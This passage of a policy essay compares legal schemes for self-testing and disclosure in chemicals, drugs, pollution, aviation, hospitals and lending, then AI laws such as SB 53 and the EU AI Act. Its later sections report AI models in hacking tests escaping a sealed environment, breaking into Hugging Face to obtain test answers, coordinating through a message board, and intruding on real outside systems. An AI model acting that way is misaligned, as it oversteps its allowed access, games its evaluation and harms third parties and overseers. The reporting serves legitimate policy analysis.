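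By the end of 2024, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had checked 15,500 REACH files covering 3,200 substances, according to the National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). That was 23% of the total, which implies about 67,000 files. Even the 3,200 substances checked far outnumber the 22 chemicals on which EPA had obtained test results. The comparison overstates Europe's lead, because many REACH files reuse old studies and several companies may register the same chemical. But companies also propose new tests, and ECHA examined 161 such proposals in 2024.

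Many of the files are poor. BMUV's *REACH Compliance* describes a screening for Germany's environment ministry that found only one file that met every requirement checked. The reviewers couldn't reach a firm conclusion on 42% of the files, often because the company had used data on a similar chemical or argued that a test was unnecessary. In other files, the company had tested a different material from the one it was registering, or hadn't followed the official test methods. A later German study had better results, but only 31% of chemicals made in large volumes had compliant files, according to the Food Packaging Forum.

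ECHA's own checks give similar results. In 2016 it made 183 checks and 168 requests for more information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). ECHA often picks files that look incomplete, so the average file is probably better than that rate suggests. Companies usually fix the problem when ECHA catches it. Of the 1,442 evaluations ECHA concluded in its first decade or so of checks, 1,235 ended with compliant information. The rate has been lower recently. In 2024 about 70% of companies supplied what ECHA asked for, and it referred the rest to national authorities, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*.

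Under REACH, it is hard for a company to have no data at all but much easier to have bad data. A company can keep selling a chemical while its file is deficient, and ECHA has checked fewer than a quarter of the files, so the cheapest strategy is to submit a file that will pass as complete and improve it only if ECHA objects.

After leaving the EU, Britain set up its own version of REACH and gave companies extra time to supply data on chemicals they had already registered in Europe. Few companies seem to have supplied the data before they had to. At the end of 2025, most British files still contained little data, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*. In many cases the tests probably exist in an EU file, but the British company hasn't yet paid for the right to use them.

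### Products that can go on sale untested

GSK's register was useful to Nissen and Wolski because GSK had run dozens of Avandia trials, many to win approval or to support new uses for the drug. If the company could have sold Avandia without trials, the 2004 settlement would have given it a reason to run fewer. The register would then have held fewer results, and its gaps would have been hard to interpret.

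A duty to test is also weaker once the product is on sale. The RECORD trial's final results came out only in 2009, after nine years and millions of prescriptions, and the BMJ's *Rosiglitazone: what went wrong?* (2010) concluded that the trial had not settled the matter. RAPS's *Study: Most Sponsors Complete Postmarketing Trials, Publish Results* covers 88 trials that companies had promised or been ordered to do after approval. Companies had completed 76 of them by the end of 2023, but had published results for only 75% of the completed safety trials, compared with 94% of the efficacy trials.

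A social media company can launch a feature without testing it on anyone, and in most places an AI developer can do the same with a model. If such a firm had to register its studies and publish the results, it could avoid the obligation by not starting any. Firms in medicine can't do this because they need studies to get their products approved. Copying medicine's register without its approval requirement could therefore reduce research.

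Regulators could make testing a condition of sale for these products too, but they would have to decide what to test for. The FDA could ask diabetes companies to count heart attacks, strokes and deaths because doctors already agreed on how to define them and why they mattered. For a new kind of product, the firm may be the only one with enough data to work out which harms are worth measuring, and it would have to do that research before any regulator could know what tests to require. Meta's early surveys of teenagers were research of this kind, and no rule required them.

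## Do firms examine themselves more when the results cannot be used against them?

Lawmakers can make voluntary research, such as Meta's early surveys of teenagers, less risky for firms by limiting how others may use the results. For example, an agency might promise not to fine a factory for a leak that the factory reports and repairs. The promise need not bind anyone else, so neighbours could still use the report to sue.

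The United States has tried use limits in at least four fields: pollution, aviation, hospitals and lending. Pollution has two competing versions.

| Scheme | What it protects | Against whom | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State environmental audit privilege | The audit report | State regulators and plaintiffs, mostly in state courts | Vary by state, but often include fixing the problem |
| EPA's Audit Policy | No documents, but EPA reduces the fine | EPA only | Prompt disclosure and repair, no serious harm, no repeat violations |
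| Aviation reporting | Crews' reports and routine flight data | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and, in some programmes, the employer | No crimes or deliberate violations |
| Patient Safety Act | Hospitals' analyses of errors | Courts, regulators and patients | The hospital prepares them for a patient safety organisation |
| Lending self-test privilege | Results of certain discrimination tests | Agencies and credit applicants | The lender corrects likely violations |

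### Why environmental audits seemed to need protection

The brewer Coors reviewed its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Colorado's health department, which would never have known about the emissions without the review, then sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to explain why firms might not want to audit themselves. By then 21 states, including Colorado, had created some form of audit privilege, which keeps audit documents out of court. Some also offered immunity, which spares a firm the penalty for violations it finds and corrects.

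Firms complained that audits gave regulators evidence. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that this evidence also reduces the reward for finding and fixing a problem. Suppose a leak will do $1 million of harm. As in one of their examples, EPA has a 30% chance of catching a firm that has audited itself, because audits leave documents behind, and a 15% chance of catching one that hasn't. EPA has to set the fine at about $3.3 million for a firm that knows about the leak from its audit to expect to pay for the full harm. A firm that never audited itself then expects to pay only $500,000.

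If the repair costs $600,000, society would gain $400,000 from finding and fixing the leak, leaving aside the cost of the audit, but the firm would lose $100,000, so it prefers not to know. If the repair costs $1.5 million, it isn't worth doing, and the audit simply doubles the firm's expected fine.

The ideal solution is to impose a fine of $3.3 million on firms that audited themselves and about $6.7 million on firms that didn't. The expected fine for an unrepaired leak would then be $1 million, whether or not the firm had audited itself. Since a regulator usually can't see how hard a firm looked for leaks, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three signs it could use instead.

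EPA could base the fine partly on how it discovered the violation. In the paper's example, 70% of the auditing firms that EPA catches are caught with revealing documents, compared with 20% of the others. EPA could therefore set a lower fine when it has such a document and a higher one when it doesn't. The right fines there are one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one. (The paper prints the lower figure as one-third, but then the sums don't balance.) In court, by contrast, an internal memo usually makes the penalty bigger.

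EPA could also reduce the fine when the firm discloses the violation itself, but a firm might then report minor problems to distract attention from serious ones. The last suggestion is an additional fine for any harm the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. This would punish ignorance directly, whereas criminal law usually punishes knowledge. To apply it, EPA would have to know what each repair should have cost. None of these three solutions keeps the audit secret from anyone.

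### What EPA offered

EPA opposed audit privileges and adopted its own Audit Policy in 1995. Under the policy, EPA can waive the entire punitive part of the fine if a firm discovers a violation through a systematic audit, or 75% of it if the firm discovers the violation some other way. The firm must report the violation within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. It must still pay whatever it saved by breaking the law.

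The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, repeat violations, and violations the firm found through legally required monitoring. The exclusion for serious harm is easy to defend, but it means EPA promises the least to firms that discover they have caused serious harm.

A model in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005) shows that leniency can also make firms less careful. Suppose a factory can comply with a rule for $30,000 a year. If it doesn't spend the money, it has a 50% chance of a violation, inspectors have a 20% chance of catching that violation, and the fine is $400,000. Neglect costs $40,000 on average, so the factory complies. Now suppose it can do an audit for $10,000 and, if it finds and reports a violation, pay only $20,000, including repairs. Neglect followed by an audit costs $20,000 on average, so the factory stops complying. But a second factory,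 which would have to spend $60,000 to comply, never did so, and under the same offer it starts to audit and make repairs. The environment may gain or lose, depending on how many factories resemble each one and on whether inspectors use the time they save well.

### What firms disclosed, and why

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that firms disclosed from 1994 to 1999 with violations that regulators found. More than 90% of the disclosed violations were reporting or record-keeping failures. Firms may have been using minor disclosures as "red herrings". A simpler explanation is that the policy reduces only the punitive part of a fine, so it is most generous for violations that saved the firm little money.

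Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, studied disclosure using records on 630,862 facilities that handle hazardous waste. Only about one facility in 2,000 disclosed anything in 2001. State immunity roughly doubled a typical facility's chance of disclosing, from about 0.02% to 0.04%. Audit privilege made no significant difference. Short and Toffel's *Turning Themselves In* also found some evidence that immunity encourages disclosure, but none that privilege does.

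Firms may care more about avoiding the fine than about keeping the report secret. A state privilege also gives them limited protection, since federal courts don't generally apply it to claims under federal law. However, both studies count disclosures rather than audits. A firm with a privileged audit can fix the problem without disclosing it, so privilege could increase self-examination without increasing disclosures. Stafford notes that no comprehensive data exist on which firms audit themselves, so nobody has really tested the main claim for privilege, that it leads firms to examine themselves more.

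Most of the evidence suggests that inspections also encourage disclosure. Stafford found that facilities with more frequent inspections were more likely to disclose, and *Turning Themselves In* found the same for those that had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or that EPA had singled out for closer scrutiny. But Stretesky, in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, compared 551 companies that had used the policy with 551 that hadn't and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased its use. In data on about 9,500 large waste facilities from 1992 to 2001, Stafford also found that states with audit privilege but no immunity tended to inspect less often, which may have undermined their own laws if inspections do encourage disclosure.

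### Did the firms that confessed improve?

Regulators rewarded disclosure with fewer inspections, but the size of the reward is unclear. Stafford estimated that disclosing in 2001 cut a typical facility's chance of an inspection in 2002 from 1.87% to 0.04%. For a typical facility with a poor record, the chance fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%. These estimates rest on only a few hundred disclosures, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but with a reward this large, disclosing a minor violation would be an easy way to avoid inspection.

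Toffel and Short (2011) also found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators inspected disclosing firms less, and concluded that the firms deserved the reduction because they had improved their compliance and environmental performance. An early version of the analysis compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that hadn't, matching them by industry and by their record over the previous two years. After disclosure, the number of toxic releases from accidents and other abnormal events fell by 20% relative to the comparison group, and clean-air inspections fell by 17%.

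The benefits went mainly to facilities with clean records. Their abnormal releases fell by 23%, while the 7% fall at facilities with poor records could easily have been due to chance. Only facilities with clean records got fewer inspections, whereas Stafford had found the biggest reduction for those with poor records. The two analyses covered different pollution laws and different periods after disclosure, which may explain why their results conflict.

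Facilities chose whether to disclose, so matching can't show that disclosure caused the improvement. A plant that has just hired a better environmental manager might both disclose old violations and have fewer spills. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that firms with poor records were less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves, and concluded that such programmes can't replace ordinary enforcement. According to a research summary on EPA's website, studies suggest the Audit Policy doesn't improve compliance rates. Facilities that disclose could still be improving without noticeably changing the overall rate, because so few disclose.

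### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it adds a report to its public database. The FAA can't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent,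 and the pilot must have had no enforcement finding in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. The offer gives pilots a strong reason to report whenever they think someone may have noticed a mistake. The reports are therefore useful for discovering hazards but not for measuring how common they are, because they over-represent events that might have led to a penalty.

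Airlines also run their own programmes. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report to a committee that usually includes the airline, the union and the FAA. The programme excludes suspected crimes, drug or alcohol abuse and intentional falsification. In flight-data programmes, airlines analyse recordings from routine flights to look for problems such as unstable landings, including those that pilots might not report. The FAA promises not to use the data for enforcement except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing.

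Protection from the FAA isn't always enough, because a pilot who reports can also lose their job. American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed in 2008, even though the FAA's protection hadn't changed, because the company and the union couldn't agree on when the airline could discipline someone who reported.

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to a joint government and industry safety team. Airlines introduced better warning systems and training in the same years, so the decline can't all be due to reporting. In 2004 Congress's audit office noted that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme for measuring whether the reporting system worked. The system plausibly did work, because a report can lead to a specific fix, such as a clearer chart or a new instruction to controllers.

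That depends on someone acting on the information. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners near the same airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

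### Hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 tried to give medicine a reporting system like aviation's. A hospital can send information about errors to a patient safety organisation, which compares it with other hospitals' reports and suggests improvements. The Act keeps this material out of lawsuits and disciplinary proceedings. A judge can release it in a criminal case, but only after reviewing it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

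In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent harm. These were the hospitals' own assessments, however, and protection wasn't the only reason to join. Under a separate rule, health insurers that sell plans on the government's exchanges can contract with larger hospitals only if those hospitals join such an organisation or have an acceptable alternative.

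Courts have disagreed about what the Act covers. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court stopped a state regulator from obtaining Walgreens' reports on pharmacy errors. In 2014 Kentucky's highest court ruled that the Act didn't protect an incident report that state rules required a hospital to keep. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of "adverse medical incidents", and in 2017 the state's supreme court held that the federal Act did not override this right. A hospital may therefore need one set of records for regulators and another for learning from its mistakes, and it can't be certain that a judge will classify them the same way.

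The inspector general found that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital were harmed by their care in October 2008, shortly before the Act's detailed rules took effect, and 25% were in October 2018. Other federal data show a larger drop among patients treated for heart attacks, from 218 harmful events per 1,000 in 2010 to 139 in 2019. Hospitals also faced new financial penalties for infections and readmissions, so neither set of figures isolates the Act's effect.

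Even with this protection, hospitals failed to record about half of the harm that the inspector general's reviewers found in the 2018 sample. The inspector general reported in 2025 that staff often didn't think of it as harm or as something they had to report, and a privilege can't do much to change that.

### Lending

Of the four fields, lending has the rule closest to protecting research. In 1996 Congress gave lenders a privilege for testing whether they discriminate. A bank might send a black customer and a white customer with similar finances to ask about a mortgage, and compare what its staff tell them. If the bank meets the privilege's conditions, neither agencies nor credit applicants can use the results against it under the equal credit or fair housing laws.

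The test has to produce information the bank couldn't get from its existing loan records, so mystery shopping qualifies but a statistical analysis of whether black borrowers paid more for their loans does not. If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the bank must correct both the cause and the effects to keep the privilege, which can include compensating customers. The bank also loses the privilege if it voluntarily publishes the results or relies on them to defend itself.

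Lenders have reason to distrust this arrangement. It doesn't cover analysis of loan records, which many lenders most want to do because pricing discrimination shows up mainly there. A bank that finds a problem also has to act before it knows whether a judge will agree that the test qualified and the correction was sufficient, and compensating customers may alert them to the problem. Many lenders therefore have a lawyer commission the work and rely on ordinary attorney-client privilege, which doesn't require them to fix anything.

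No agency publishes a count of how often lenders use the privilege, and reported court decisions about it are scarce. The privilege is still in force, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the equal credit rules, proposed dropping liability for policies that disadvantage a protected group without any intent to discriminate. Lenders who expect less liability may now have less need for the privilege, but they may also have less reason to test.

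### Does the protection hide wrongdoing?

Prosecutors and victims' lawyers object that a firm could put its most damaging documents in an audit file and call them privileged. EPA shared this concern and questioned whether states with broad privilege laws could still enforce federal pollution law. Texas narrowed its law in response in 1997. According to Stafford, opponents of EPA's own policy argued that even reducing fines protects polluters and gives them less reason to comply.

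Defenders of use limits reply that the limits cover the analysis but leave the underlying facts available. A patient can still get the medical chart and question the nurse, investigators can still examine a crashed aircraft, and an inspector can still measure a chimney's emissions. This is a good reply when someone else can find the facts with reasonable effort. But without the hospital's analysis, a patient may not know which question to ask.

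As with research under lawyers' privilege, the reply is much weaker when a study creates new facts. If a bank's mystery shoppers discover that staff discourage black customers, the loan files may show nothing, because those customers never applied. The requirement to correct violations partly answers the objection, since victims get a remedy even if they never see the results. State audit privileges often have a similar condition. But the firm itself decides, at least at first, whether it has found a violation and done enough about it.

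Aviation's protections for self-reporting exclude deliberate wrongdoing. This discourages little reporting because most pilots who make a mistake know it was unintentional. But if a company's study finds that its product causes harm and the company keeps selling it, the harm is no longer accidental, and an exclusion for deliberate acts could remove the protection when the company most wants it.

### Which features go with more reporting?

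There is better evidence that relief from punishment encourages self-examination than that secrecy does. States with immunity had more environmental disclosures, but states with privilege alone did not. Pilots file many reports under a program that limits their punishment. These are only correlations, because no scheme assigned protection at random and states that adopt immunity may differ in other ways. In aviation the mechanism is at least clear, since pilots get the benefit only if they file a report.

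Firms that face a realistic chance of getting caught are also generally more likely to disclose violations. A firm that expects no inspection gains nothing from a promise of leniency, so a limit on using disclosures against firms probably works best alongside enforcement. Regulators may have caused some of this correlation by concentrating inspections on the facilities with the most violations to disclose.

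Who receives the report and how clear the conditions for protection are may matter too. NASA can't suspend a pilot's licence, and a pilot can tell fairly quickly whether a mistake qualifies for protection. Hospitals and lenders have to guess what a judge will decide years later. That could help explain why aviation reports seem to far outnumber tests under the lending privilege, but reporting a mistake also takes far less work than designing a study. Most of the successful reporting in these schemes concerns events that somebody had already noticed or rules that the firm already knew. To use the lending privilege, a firm has to look for a harm and create new evidence of it, and this is also the scheme that shows the least sign of use.

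## What must AI developers disclose, and how have they responded?

AI developers look for harms mainly through safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. For instance, researchers might test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by giving it software with known flaws and counting how many it exploits. They sometimes switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse such requests, to learn what it could do for someone who had got round them.

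The result of a safety test depends heavily on how hard the researchers try. Suppose a model can break into a system on one attempt in ten. A test with one attempt will probably record a failure, while a test with ten has about a 65% chance of recording at least one success. A developer that has to publish its results can therefore make its model look safer by testing it less thoroughly.

### The main laws

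| Law | Must the developer test? | Who sees the results? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | As far as its own published framework commits it to | The public sees summaries for released models, and a state office sees summaries for internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, with a different state agency | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
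| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models | Mainly the European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about the risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

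The law sets no minimum for these assessments. A developer's framework must cover the subject, but it can promise only light testing, which is an easier promise to keep. Each violation of the framework can cost up to $1 million, so a developer that promises demanding tests takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. An early dispute was about a framework's wording. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's language was ambiguous.

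Developers also use models internally before releasing them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena warn that such a reporting duty, without a minimum standard for the assessment, rewards companies for skipping the assessment or doing it badly. Skipped or poor assessments would defeat the purpose of SB 53, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe in *Trust but Verify* (2026) as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy.

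The public can't get the internal-use summaries through California's public records law. In the documents it publishes, a developer can black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. But nothing in SB 53 limits how the summaries can be used, including by the attorney general against the developer. The law also leaves other legal rights intact, so someone suing a developer can still ask for the full assessment in discovery.

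SB 53 leaves out most of the harms users currently sue over. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Worsening users' depression falls outside that definition, so SB 53 doesn't require a developer to study whether its chatbot does this or to publish any study it does.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that bring it close to California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the Act and to enforce it. The department might therefore be able to fill some of the gaps, whereas California's emergency office has very little power to write rules.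 Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires some developers to test their models. Its strictest rules apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

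A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model, including evaluation results, by the time they put the model on the market. They publish only a summary, and only if that would help assess or reduce the risks. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

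Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can penalise a developer for not testing, while California can do so only if not testing breaks the developer's own framework.

A federal law could still override the state laws, and SB 53 provides that it yields to federal law in that case. In January 2026 the US Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department then joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI law, the only state law singled out in President Trump's order on state AI laws. Draft bills in both the House and the Senate would override state AI laws, but California was still implementing SB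 53 in November.

### A breach that no law made OpenAI report

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of two models in a sealed environment, with some safeguards switched off. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

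California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury or death. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the breach arguably didn't qualify. An official from California's emergency office told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. At the same hearing, the chair of the legislature's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

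OpenAI therefore largely determined what the public learned. It gave access to investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, who reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, though it had noticed irregularities in May, well before then. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Those questions matter most for negligence, and a court could compel answers to them.

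OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion is only weak evidence that developers will volunteer bad news, because Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a hijacked German website, a May incident that the company had not disclosed.

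OpenAI's next announcement is better evidence because no outside victim forced the company to make it. Less than a month after the breach, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that an upcoming model called Astra had crossed its threshold for critical cybersecurity risk, meaning that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated attacks by itself. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until the company had stronger security. The announcement also showed that OpenAI was still running the kind of test that had just embarrassed it.

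OpenAI also asked California to toughen SB 53, reversing its earlier opposition to AI safety legislation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). One possible reason is that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet, as Arnold and Llerena point out. A stricter law would expose OpenAI's competitors to the same scrutiny.

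### Anthropic's reports and the subpoenas

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real. On 9 October, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described more unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

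Officials acted on Anthropic's October report almost at once. Curi reports that President Trump's AI task force responded to the company's "fraudulent" use of government systems by announcing that the whole industry must report and fix such incidents immediately. Anthropic's candour thus led to criticism of the company and a new demand on its competitors.

The FTC sent its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October, five days after the report. The report can't have started the investigation, because Walker (2026) had already described it on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. By then the companies were already facing scrutiny over incidents they hadn't disclosed, and earlier reports may have contributed to the investigation.

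Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. With these, it could compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. Curi's source said the agency planned to make executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those organisations include outside evaluators, a developer couldn't keep a test from the FTC by having someone else run it.

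The record shows that litigants have used Anthropic's reports less. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day of the subpoenas, but that suit was over whether the company had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. California's attorney general has said he is investigating the Hugging Face breach, and he told an industry event that his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

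Anthropic published its October report after the FTC investigation had become public, so the threat of exposure did not immediately stop it from publishing. However, the company did change its research by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar accidents, but Anthropic will learn less about how its models behave on the real internet until it finds a safe way to restore access.

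Outside auditors may soon provide another check. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so some may choose their auditors before they know what standard the auditors will apply.

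### Lawsuits over harm to users

Most injury lawsuits against AI developers concern chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. According to their complaint, the company's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Without scanning users' messages, a developer would have no such record but also no way to intervene.

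Discovery in these cases has so far brought out much less than it did at Meta. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle several families' suits, so no trial made their internal research public. Discovery could reach further, judging by a copyright suit in which judges ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. If judges in injury cases ordered similar disclosure, plaintiffs could do the study that the developer had avoided, and the developer would first see the results in court.

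In October 2025, two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI voluntarily published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages meant roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

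OpenAI published these figures alongside good news, saying that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in such conversations 65–80% less often. The figures also count distressed people without showing whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. OpenAI would need an experiment like Meta's Project Mercury to learn that, and the results would be much more dangerous in court.

The October figures could help future plaintiffs show that OpenAI knew how many of its users were at risk. They are less useful in the early cases, because the deaths came before OpenAI published the figures, and plaintiffs would still need to find out when the company first had them. Seven more suits, filed in California ten days after the figures appeared, relied heavily on the users' own conversations. They also treated the lack of testing as part of the wrong, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing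 into one week to release a model before Google did.

### Are AI companies studying their users less?

After the March 2026 verdicts against Meta, CNBC reported a warning much like Eberly's, that AI companies would study their users less. No one has published a count of such studies at AI companies before and after the verdicts, so the warning remains a prediction.

The nearest substitutes don't measure the research itself. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored what developers publish, and it came out before the verdicts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine AI companies twice a year, warns that many of them are quietly weakening their safety commitments, according to KQED. That would fit a chilling effect, but a company might weaken its commitments because of competition rather than lawsuits. It might also keep doing research that it no longer promises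 to do.

Reports from inside OpenAI have the same problem. WIRED reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. The complaint was mainly that the company held back unwelcome findings, which implies that its researchers were still producing them. Job losses are also an unlikely subject for a product liability suit, so fear of bad publicity explains the caution better than fear of legal discovery.

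By early October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson was in a good position to judge, but one resignation can't show whether the company cancelled any tests, let alone whether it did so because others might read the results.

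The FTC may have the best baseline for measuring changes in companies' testing, because it ordered seven chatbot companies to provide information about their testing in 2025, before the Meta verdicts. If it asked the same companies the same questions again, it could see which tests they had dropped.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City regulated algorithm testing well before any state regulated frontier AI. Since 5 July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). An employer must have had an audit within the past year and must post a summary of the results online.

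The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, which is below 0.8, a common rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't ban tools with low ratios, but it requires firms to produce and publish evidence that others could use against them in discrimination suits under other laws.

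For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to job applicants from only 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The employer decides, at least at first, whether its tool does so, and an employer that says its recruiters make the real decisions needs no audit. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that has exempted itself or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The silent firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model poses the same problem, which arises here even though the law requires both testing and disclosure.

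Nearly all the audits that employers posted showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also let employers leave out some historical data if they disclose this, and let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

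New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The department relied mostly on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm assessed them, and it had received only two complaints in two years. With fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation, an employer that feared a bad result had little reason to commission an audit.

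SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it covers developers based on computing power and revenue, which they can't easily dispute. But developers still choose their own tests, as New York's auditors largely do, and the state has no routine way to check the results against the models.

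## How can regulators get AI test results without rewarding ignorance?

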